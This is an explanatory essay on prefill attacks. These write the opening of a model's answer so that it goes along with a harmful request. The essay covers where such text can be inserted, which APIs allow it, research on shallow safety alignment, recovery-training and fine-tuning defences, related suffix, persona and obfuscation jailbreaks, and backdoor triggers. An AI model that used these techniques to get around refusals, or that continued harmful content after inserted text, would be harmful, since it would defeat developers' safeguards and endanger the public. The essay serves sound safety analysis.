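# Whether robustness to prefill attacks is a meaningful safety goal for deployed models

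## What a prefill attack is and what resisting one means

A prefill attack is a way to get a language model to produce something it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, usually one that goes along with the request, and the model continues from there. The request itself can stay unchanged.

Developers disagree about whether to train models to resist prefill attacks. Some providers no longer let customers write in the model's turn, some run a separate check on the model's output, and some publish models that anyone can download and retrain. Each of these choices changes how useful the training would be.

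### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this for each token in the answer.

A conversation is also such a sequence. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to its software for running open models, explains how the software turns a list of messages into a single run of tokens, with special markers that show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, and assistant (the model). To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model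 may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The markers show whose turn it is, but nothing in the sequence records who wrote the words. If someone else puts a sentence in the assistant's turn, the model receives the same tokens as if it had written the sentence itself.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put this formally. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the request, and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the answer. In ordinary use the model draws each token from

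$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer tokens before position $t$. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own first token comes at position $k+1$:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The number $k$ can be small or large. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on a defence, distinguishes a short fixed prefill, such as an agreeable opening phrase, from a deep prefill that runs to several sentences or a whole part of the answer.

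To see why this works, suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and the model has these made-up probabilities.

| Position in the answer | Next token starts a refusal | Next token goes along with the request |
|---|---|---|
| First token, nothing inserted | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Sixth token, after five agreeable tokens | 0.03 | 0.97 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that an agreeable first token always leads to four more. Without an attack, the model is then still complying with the request at the sixth token in 0.02 × 0.97 of cases, or about 2 percent. If an attacker supplies the five agreeable tokens, the figure is 97 percent. The attack leaves both rows of the table unchanged but removes the factor of 0.02, which provided nearly all of the protection.

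The first row is plausible. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1 percent of the time. The second row follows from how people usually write. In the text that models learn from, a writer who has just agreed to explain something seldom refuses immediately afterwards.

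### Where the inserted text can go

A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn for the model to continue, and most prefills are harmless. *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, a page the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote for its customers, shows a prefill that opens a block of Python code so that the model returns only a program. Developers have also used prefills to start an answer in a fixed data format or to skip a preamble. Safety researchers use them to see how a model behaves in situations it would rarely reach on its own. A prefill becomes an attack when it is meant to get the model to produce what it would otherwise refuse.

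The prefilled text can go in three places. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three with a harmless question about whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 normally picks indie games, so the inserted text favoured blockbusters.

A partial-turn prefill is an unfinished last answer that the model has to complete. In this version, the researchers wrote about the first 25 words, stopped mid-sentence, and let the model continue.

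A full-turn prefill is one or more complete earlier assistant turns that the model never wrote. Here the researchers added a complete answer choosing blockbusters, then asked for a final decision in a user message. The model then began a new turn with a false record of what it had said before.

The third kind tampers with the reasoning stage. Many current models reason in a separate stretch of text before they answer, and the researchers started that reasoning for the model and cut it off halfway. An attacker can also make the model skip the stage. This often happens as a side effect of a partial-turn prefill. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning before the model has written any.

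Full-turn prefill is generally a weaker attack than partial-turn prefill, because the model starts its new answer itself and can refuse from the first token. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study of how to get models to reveal hidden objectives, also treats it as weaker. The study used full-turn prefill on OpenAI's models because OpenAI's interface did not support partial-turn prefill.

With reasoning models, an attack's success can depend on where the prefill is placed. Struppek and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, with a large set of prefills. When they placed the prefills in the reasoning stage, 25 percent of the requests got a harmful answer from at least one prefill. When they skipped the reasoning stage and prefilled the answer, the share was at least 99 percent. Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused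 in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted those cases as successful attacks, which seems right when the model runs on the attacker's own computer and the attacker can read everything, but less so when a provider hides the reasoning.

### Who can insert it

A person using an ordinary chat app normally writes only user messages. The people who can prefill are developers, who reach a model through a programming interface (an API), and anyone who runs a model on their own machine.

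| | Hosted model, prefill off | Hosted model, prefill on | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-turn prefill | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full-turn prefill | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with the reasoning | No | With some providers | Yes |

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface accepts a partial-turn prefill on Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error on all others. Developers may still write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Anthropic uses "prefill" only for the unfinished last message, while researchers use the word more widely. OpenAI also accepts assistant messages as input and presumes that the model produced them. Disabling partial-turn prefill therefore leaves developers largely free to supply earlier messages in the model's name.

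The newest Claude models are a partial exception. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a check that rejects a request if the developer has changed earlier messages and sends back the reasoning that the model wrote after them. The check therefore only covers conversations that include the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the purpose is to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, so any protection against inserted turns is a by-product. Developers also can't forge the reasoning itself, because Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to each block of reasoning and verifies it when the block is sent back.

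DeepSeek is an example of the middle column. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists one experimental setting that forces the model to begin its answer with supplied text, and another that supplies the start of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported this kind of tampering through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models in one interface. Older Claude models also belong in this column, but Anthropic's interface turns reasoning off if a developer requests it and also sends a prefill.

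An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run, so nobody can stop a user from prefilling its output. Hugging Face's software has documented options for continuing an unfinished answer and unfinished reasoning, and without them a user could still write the tokens by hand. The user can also remove any filter that came with the model, which is why Struppek and colleagues say that open-weight models must rely mainly on what training has put into the weights.

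### What it means to resist

Most of this debate uses terms from Qi and colleagues. Shallow alignment is safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which they reported in 2024 models. Deep alignment is safety training that lets the model stop or change course at any point in an answer.

Suppose the 3 percent chance of switching to a refusal at the sixth token, in the invented example above, also applied at every later token. About 22 percent of the attacked answers would then still be complying after fifty tokens, and about 5 percent after a hundred. So a model does not need a high chance of refusing at any one position, provided the chance does not fade. Real probabilities vary with the content, though, and a model that starts refusing after a hundred tokens may already have given away something useful.

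Resisting a prefill is also different from noticing one. Wang and colleagues use the term prefill awareness for a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own, and they measured it separately from whether the model moved back toward its usual answer. One often happened without the other. When they tampered with the start of Claude Opus 4.5's answer, the model followed the inserted text in 28 percent of trials even though it said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own. In another 12 percent, it returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion. The results show that a model can follow text it recognizes as inserted, but the questions were about matters like video games, where nothing was at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence about harmful requests.

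The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, and it depends on how success is counted. Struppek and colleagues tested 179 requests with 23 kinds of prefill and five variants of each kind. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate judging models both rated it as strong, usable help. They report one rate for the single most effective kind of prefill and another that counts a request as lost if any of the 115 attempts succeeds. For GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, the first rate was 74 percent and the second was close to 100 percent.

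They also asked each question 115 times with no prefill, a useful comparison in any study of this kind. Without a prefill, one version of DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests. A high success rate for prefill attacks against such a model mostly reflects how weakly it refused to begin with.

### What would make resistance a meaningful goal

Qi and colleagues want safety training to reach well past the first tokens of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead proposes keeping the training concentrated early in the answer, but having the model assess the request there rather than give a stock refusal. Providers that have withdrawn partial-turn prefill treat the problem as one of access. Others rely on output classifiers, which are separate models or probes that check an answer, often as it is written, and can block it. For open-weight models, one camp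 holds that resistance is irrelevant, since anyone who can prefill a downloaded model can also retrain it or use abliteration, which means editing the weights to remove the tendency to refuse. Struppek and colleagues disagree, and urge developers of these models to prioritise defences against prefilling. Another argument is that models working as agents, taking many steps with tools, need to resist inserted turns even where partial-turn prefill has been withdrawn.

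These positions partly talk past one another, because they have different deployments in mind. Four tests help to separate them. Resistance to prefill attacks is a meaningful goal for a given model to the extent that:

1. The attack is available where the model is deployed. This has to be asked for each kind of prefill, since an interface that rejects an unfinished answer may still accept an invented history.
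2. No cheaper safeguard covers it. If a rejected request or an output classifier stops the same harm, training has to offer something more to justify its cost, which includes any harmless requests that the model starts to refuse.
3. The attacker has no equally easy alternative. Blocking one route achieves little if another takes the same effort and gives answers of the same quality.
4. Success on it brings other benefits, for example against jailbreaks that never touch the model's turn, or when a model wanders into a harmful answer with no attacker present.

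The fourth test is whether learning to abandon a harmful answer partway through also protects a model in other situations. If it does, the training could still benefit a model that fails the other three tests, which concern only whether prefill attacks themselves are worth stopping.

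## The case for safety training that reaches past the first tokens

Supporters of deeper safety training see the prefill attack as the simplest way to exploit a more general weakness. If a model can refuse only at the start of its answer, any attack that gets it past the start will work, including a well-chosen prompt, so disabling prefill doesn't fix the weakness. Qi and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and most later work builds on their experiments.

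### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The base version has only learned to predict text. The developer trained the aligned version further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The test requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

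"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports an experiment that reversed the prefill attack by giving base models the opening of a refusal and letting them continue. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4 percent. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. Even with the least effective refusal opening for each model, they fell to 16.4 and 14.1 percent. These models had no safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to refuse usually continues. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

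To find out whether the aligned models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, token by token. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety training undone to write harmful answers to the 330 requests, and fed these answers to both models. At each position $t$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

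$$D_t = \sum_v P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<t}$ is the harmful answer up to that position, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same predictions.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If the base model refuses with probability 0.30 and the aligned model with probability 0.98, the divergence is about 1.09. If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.03 after five harmful tokens, the divergence is about 0.002. For both pairs of models, the real divergence was also high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

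Attack success rates follow the same pattern. Given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully for 42.1 percent of requests. The rate rose to 51.5 percent with 10 tokens, 56.1 percent with 20, and 57.0 percent with 40. Most of the effect therefore came from the first 5 tokens, and the next 35 added only about 15 percentage points.

These models are old, but newer ones of similar size do no better. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues ran a different prefill attack on four models. It succeeded 23.0 percent of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1 percent against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 96.1 percent against Alibaba's more recent Qwen-3-8B. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into the first stage of training, still calls genuinely deep alignment an open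 challenge.

All of these measurements come from open models, though. A researcher needs the base model to compute the divergence, and companies generally don't release the base versions of their hosted models, so outsiders can't check directly whether those models' safety training is shallow in this sense.

### Why training settles on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to what the training data leave out. When people write example answers for a model to imitate, they don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for answers it wrote itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets penalised for continuing one. Making harmful openings rare is also enough to make whole harmful answers rare.

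Bach and colleagues attribute the cause to the training process. Training changes a model's weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for each token in an example. They argue that this signal weakens along the answer, for two reasons. The signal from a later token is diluted because it passes through a longer context. Early tokens are also part of the context for everything that follows, so the weights that govern them receive adjustments from many later predictions too. On this account, safety training leaves the change to the later part of the answer unfinished.

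They looked for the unfinished parts by counting "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 of these at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. They then lowered the probability of such tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text. The success rate of a four-token prefill attack fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and scores on most ability tests changed by only a point or two.

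This is good evidence that protection is missing in the later part of an answer. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because pushing a model away from its base version at every token should make it less compliant whatever made the original training shallow. The token counts are also hard to interpret, because they are highest at the start, where safety training supposedly worked best. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to contention during training and the lower late count to a lack of signal, so they interpret the same measure in opposite ways early and late in the answer. They also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 aligned one, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

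Two other papers from 2026 trace the problem to how little the later tokens have to teach. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that penalises harmful answers as a whole. Let $h_t$ now stand for the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

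to the gradient, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In words, training can only adjust a token to the extent that the choice of token changes how harmful the answer will turn out to be. If an agreeable opening always leads to a harmful answer and a refusal never does, the opening settles the matter and every later position contributes exactly zero. Real answers aren't so clear-cut, but Young also shows that the contribution shrinks smoothly as a position matters less.

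*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training on written refusals. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. In the paper's measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both refusals and harmful answers, but stayed well short of the near-certainty that the paper's proof assumes.

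The accounts agree on a good deal, but they differ on whether refusing late in an answer is inherently hard to train. Qi and colleagues' remedy suggests that it isn't. They placed refusals as many as 100 tokens into an answer, and the model learned from only 256 such examples. Ordinary training probably just lacks examples of late refusals.

### Training a model to turn back

The remedy uses what Qi and colleagues call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The researchers cut off the harmful answer after its first $k$ tokens, attach the refusal there, and train the model to produce the refusal. The joined text reads oddly because it switches from answer to refusal mid-sentence, and people writing training data would be unlikely to produce such text.

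The full procedure, which they applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat, has three steps:

1. Collect 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. The harmful answers came from a copy of the model whose safety training they had undone, and the refusals from the original.
2. Each time an example comes up, draw $k$ at random. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely.
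3. Mix in harmless instructions, paired with the answers that the original model gave to them, so that the model doesn't drift on ordinary requests.

The training then minimises

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are a harmless instruction and its answer, and $\alpha$, set to 0.2, is the weight on safety. The loss counts only the refusal tokens in the first term, so the model never learns to write the harmful part.

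Afterwards, the divergence from the base model stayed much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. Attack success rates fell across the board:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
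| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training appeared to make the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. But that score would barely change if the model had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which is the side effect to worry about most.

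Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so the gains might simply reflect more ordinary safety training. Qi and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they compared the new model only with the original. Lyu and colleagues later tested this for prefill attacks. They used the same safety data to train one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens. A 25-token prefill succeeded 75.3 percent of the time against the first copy and 3.8 percent of the time against the second. So the added protection against prefill attacks comes from the harmful openings in the training data.

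Young offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose training adds a penalty whenever the model fails to start turning back after a harmful opening. At positions where the opening has already settled the outcome, the best response to that penalty is to add a constant to the log-odds of turning back. A constant of 3, for instance, would raise a 3 percent chance at each token to about 38 percent. But the guarantee covers only harmful openings like those in training, and later attackers have beaten this remedy by searching for other kinds of openings.

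### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues' other remedy addresses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the adjustments were largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model had given the harmful answer almost no probability. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

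Training on harmless data can cause similar but milder damage. When a model was trained on a dataset of database queries, it gave harmful answers 13.6 percent of the time after ten steps and 14.9 percent after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cause again lies in the first tokens of the answer. Aligned models assign very high probability to cheerful stock phrases at the start of an answer. The new data lack these phrases, so training makes large corrections early on, and these may also weaken refusals.

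If so much depends on the first tokens, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could protect those tokens in particular. The proposed loss is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

averaged over the training data, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds position $t$ to the original model. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

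$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability the model now gives the training token divided by the probability the original model gave it. The ratio and the weight both start at 1, so training begins as usual. Once the model has made a token ten times more likely than before, the weight is about 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2, and about 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Training therefore soon has little further effect on the probabilities of the first few tokens, but continues almost as usual for later ones.

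| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, protected | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an always-obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers behind a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The percentages are the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, and in the last row they apply to requests that contain the trigger. The protection mostly preserved useful learning. Llama-2 scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on a summarisation task, with a larger drop on school mathematics, from 41.7 to 37.4. Tightly constraining every token position kept the model just as safe but reduced its mathematics score to 2.1. Some of the safety benefit also came from a warm-up, in which the size of the training steps rises gradually over the first ten. Without it,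 the protected Llama-2 model still gave harmful answers 29.1 percent of the time after the first kind of data and 69.6 percent after the second.

This remedy protects the shallow alignment instead of deepening it. It does nothing against a prefill, and combining it with recovery training brought no consistent improvement. It also works only where the company chooses the fine-tuning loss, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them in the ordinary way. Its main value to the case for deeper training is as further evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

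### Whether a prompt can do the work of a prefill

The suffix and sampling results in the first table above matter most for a provider that has already switched prefill off. The argument behind them fits in one line. For a prompt $x'$ that an attacker has written,

$$P(\text{harmful answer} \mid x') \approx P(\text{agreeable opening} \mid x') \times P(\text{no turning back} \mid x', \text{opening})$$

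A prefill sets the first factor to 1, but a prompt may succeed just by raising it. In the invented example from the previous section, the factors were 0.02 and 0.97. A prompt that raised the first to 0.60 would get a harmful answer 58 percent of the time, even though the attacker wrote none of the model's turn. Recovery training is meant to lower the second factor, so it should help against both prompts and prefills.

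In a suffix attack, the attacker runs an automatic search for a string of characters to add to the end of the request, usually one that makes an agreeable opening as likely as possible. Studies of models' internal activity also locate the effect close to the start of the answer. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), these suffixes act through the few template tokens that come just before the model begins to write, by crowding out the influence of the request itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that removing these tokens cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0 to 58.9 percent.

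Recovery training helps against suffix attacks, though less than against prefills. Qi and colleagues ran a new search against each model and averaged the three most successful of ten runs, so the remaining 18 to 19 percent success rate reflects attacks designed for the retrained model. When Bach and colleagues tested the same remedy on the same model, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 51.0 to 1.6 percent, but the 51.0 had a standard deviation of 42.9, which shows that these searches are erratic. In both studies, some of the benefit may come from the ordinary refusals in the training mix.

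Repeated sampling exploits the opening of a response even more plainly. The attacker sends the same request many times, varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens, and keeps the worst answer. With the invented figures above, a single attempt succeeds about 2 percent of the time, but at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds about 86 percent of the time. A provider can fix the sampling settings, but users can still ask again. The same arithmetic applies when a model produces a bad opening by chance, with nobody attacking it.

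Other prompt attacks work differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked at three kinds, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction that represents harmfulness. They found a direction for refusal in a similar way. They could then measure how strongly each signal was present while the model read a successful attack:

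- Persona framing, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Automated rewriting, in which another model keeps rephrasing the request until it works, suppressed the harm signal.
- Code obfuscation, which hides the request inside a programming task, suppressed both, so that the request looked much like a harmless one.

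Persona framing therefore resembles a suffix attack, because the model detects the harm but doesn't begin to refuse. With the other two, the model misclassifies the request as harmless, which leads to the agreeable opening. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similar split, in which persuasive arguments sometimes made a model treat a harmful request as harmless, while suffixes and templates mostly suppressed refusal.

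Deeper safety training could still help a model that has been fooled in this way, if the model detects the harm partway through its answer. Chua and colleagues found some support for this. Averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answers, the harm and refusal signals came back strongly for persona framing and rewriting, though the models kept answering. This may be the most encouraging result for deeper training, because it suggests that many models already have the information they would need to stop and only need to learn to act on it. For code obfuscation, the signals stayed weak even while the model was writing.

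It doesn't follow that a model needs depth to withstand these prompts. Chua and colleagues trained one copy of each model on ordinary refusals, and another to make the two signals rise together, both when reading the request and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| | Original | Ordinary refusals | Coupled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
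| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless questions refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Training on ordinary refusals stopped rewriting and persuasion attacks almost completely, but it also made the model refuse more than twice as many harmless questions. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, the same sort of training left a 25-token prefill working three times in four. The models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer can fix much of the weakness to prompts by improving the model's initial decision about whether to refuse, without teaching it to stop once it has started to comply. Ordinary refusals worked less well on Qwen-2.5-7B, where persuasion still succeeded 27.5 percent of the time, against 4.0 percent with coupled signals.

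Chua and colleagues also tried coupling the signals only at the request or only in the answer. Each version cut average attack success about as much as using both, though the two versions worked against different attacks. Using both led to the fewest refusals of harmless questions, possibly because a model with a second chance to catch a harmful answer can be less cautious at the start. If so, safety training that reaches past the first tokens would be useful even to a provider whose customers can't prefill, because it would reduce mistaken refusals.

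*ShallowDefend* shows how far the alternative can go when the model's first judgement improves. Its model assesses the request and commits to a decision before replying. The trained model diverges from the untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and then less as the reply goes on. For most of the reply, then, the safety training is no deeper than before in Qi and colleagues' sense. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply's safety shifted in the direction of the new decision, although training had made the reply somewhat harder to shift. Anyone who can write in the model's turn can overwrite that decision directly, which a customer who can only send prompts cannot do.

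## The case for closing the interface instead

A provider that runs a model on its own computers decides which requests reach the model. If a request ends with an unfinished assistant message, the provider's software can return an error instead of passing the text to the model. Supporters of this approach want providers to reject such requests and save their training effort for attacks they can't block this way.

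Closing the interface gives more certainty than training does. Suppose training cut the success rate of a prefill attack to 1 percent per attempt. An attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a rule that rejects prefilled requests would block every attempt. The rule also can't make the model refuse harmless questions more often. But it takes prefilling away from customers who used it for ordinary reasons, so the case for closing the interface depends partly on how well they can manage without it.

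### What customers used prefilling for

Anthropic once promoted prefilling. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the company told developers that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve results. Besides fixed formats and skipped preambles, it suggested using them to keep the model in character during role-play. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide, it offers replacements for the common uses:

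| Old use of prefilling | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a fixed data format | Structured outputs, or just asking for the format |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that only accepts labels from a fixed list |
| Skipping introductory phrases | An instruction in the system prompt, plus software that strips any phrase that slips through |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks the model to go on |
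| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or context supplied through tools |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request |

Structured outputs are the most important of these. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain, and the provider guarantees that the answer fits it. These features usually work by ruling out, at each step, any token that would break the format. They enforce a format better than a prefill does, because a prefill only starts the format and the model can later depart from it.

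Most of the other replacements for prefill move the developer's words out of the model's turn. The model still reads them, but it writes its own first token and can refuse there. Structured outputs do restrict the first token, so a provider has to make sure the model can still decline when it must follow a strict format.

The last row of the table is hard to separate from an attack, because a developer who prefilled an answer to get past a mistaken refusal used the same method as an attacker. Only the request was different, so a rule about the order of messages would apply equally to both. Anthropic responds that Claude now makes fewer such mistakes, though customers with unusual but legitimate requests may not always find this to be true.

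### How OpenAI and Anthropic closed it

OpenAI has given safety as its reason for not allowing prefilling. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a staff member wrote that OpenAI had no plans to allow it. The staff member would have liked to release it, but said it was so effective that it got around some of the company's policy and safety training.

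In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, urged Anthropic to disable prefilling, as OpenAI had. He argued that no model defended perfectly against it, and said OpenAI kept it off even though customers loved the control it gave them. In his view, if every major provider disabled it, none would lose customers to a rival that still offered it, but each provider that kept offering it made the others more likely to give in and offer it too. He was open to the objection that prefilling adds little to the harm people can already do with other jailbreaks.

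The proposal was a reply to evhub, an Anthropic researcher who had asked what the company should do differently. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that AI companies should work on resisting jailbreaks mainly as practice for more serious problems later, and that switching off a feature gives them no practice. The objection is fair, because a company that closes the interface learns nothing about how to make a model stop partway through a harmful response. But it matters less to a provider that only wants to stop misuse of its current product. A reply on Anthropic's behalf gave one reason for keeping the feature: the company thought its output classifiers were robust to prefilling.

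Anthropic was also training its models to resist prefill attacks while it offered prefilling as a feature. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports that such attacks sometimes worked. A dedicated internal test found the weakness "quite serious" in an early version of Opus 4, and targeted training then reduced it to a level only slightly worse than in earlier models. In the printed example, the model refuses a request for dangerous weapons advice, then gives several paragraphs of it after a prefill reverses the refusal.

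Early versions of Opus 4 often obeyed system prompts that told them to do harm. After further training the model rarely did, and the remaining cases generally combined a harmful system prompt with an extensive prefill. Anthropic said the attacker usually had to insert text at every turn, and often needed detailed expert knowledge to write it. Training had made the attack take more work, but a determined developer could still succeed. Anthropic called the weaknesses concerning, but said they didn't undermine its protections against the gravest misuse, which rely on safeguards outside the model.

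Less than nine months later, Anthropic began withdrawing prefilling. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, structured outputs became available for testing on November 14, 2025, and left testing on January 29, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed on February 5 without support for prefilling. Developers who had used prefilling to force an output format therefore had a finished replacement only a week before the first model that required one, although they could stay on older models.

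Anthropic says it withdrew prefilling because models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most tasks that used prefilling no longer require it. It doesn't mention attacks. Prefilling also fitted poorly with the models' shift towards extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering. Anthropic had never supported the two together, and according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer turn reasoning off on that model. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic accepted OpenAI's safety argument, even though it has the same effect on attackers.

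### Where prefilling still works

Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept a prefill, so Anthropic's interface will not be fully closed until the company retires them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 but still lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as a current model. An attacker who wants to prefill Claude through Anthropic's own interface must use one of these older models, which limits what the attacker can gain.

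For other companies' models, whether a user can prefill a response often depends on the host. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider on OpenRouter, covering 14 developers. They sent each one three harmless unfinished answers and checked whether the model completed the sentence or started over. Only 23 combinations completed the sentence all three times, and these included the 22 models that the study counts as open to tampering. Those 22 included Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

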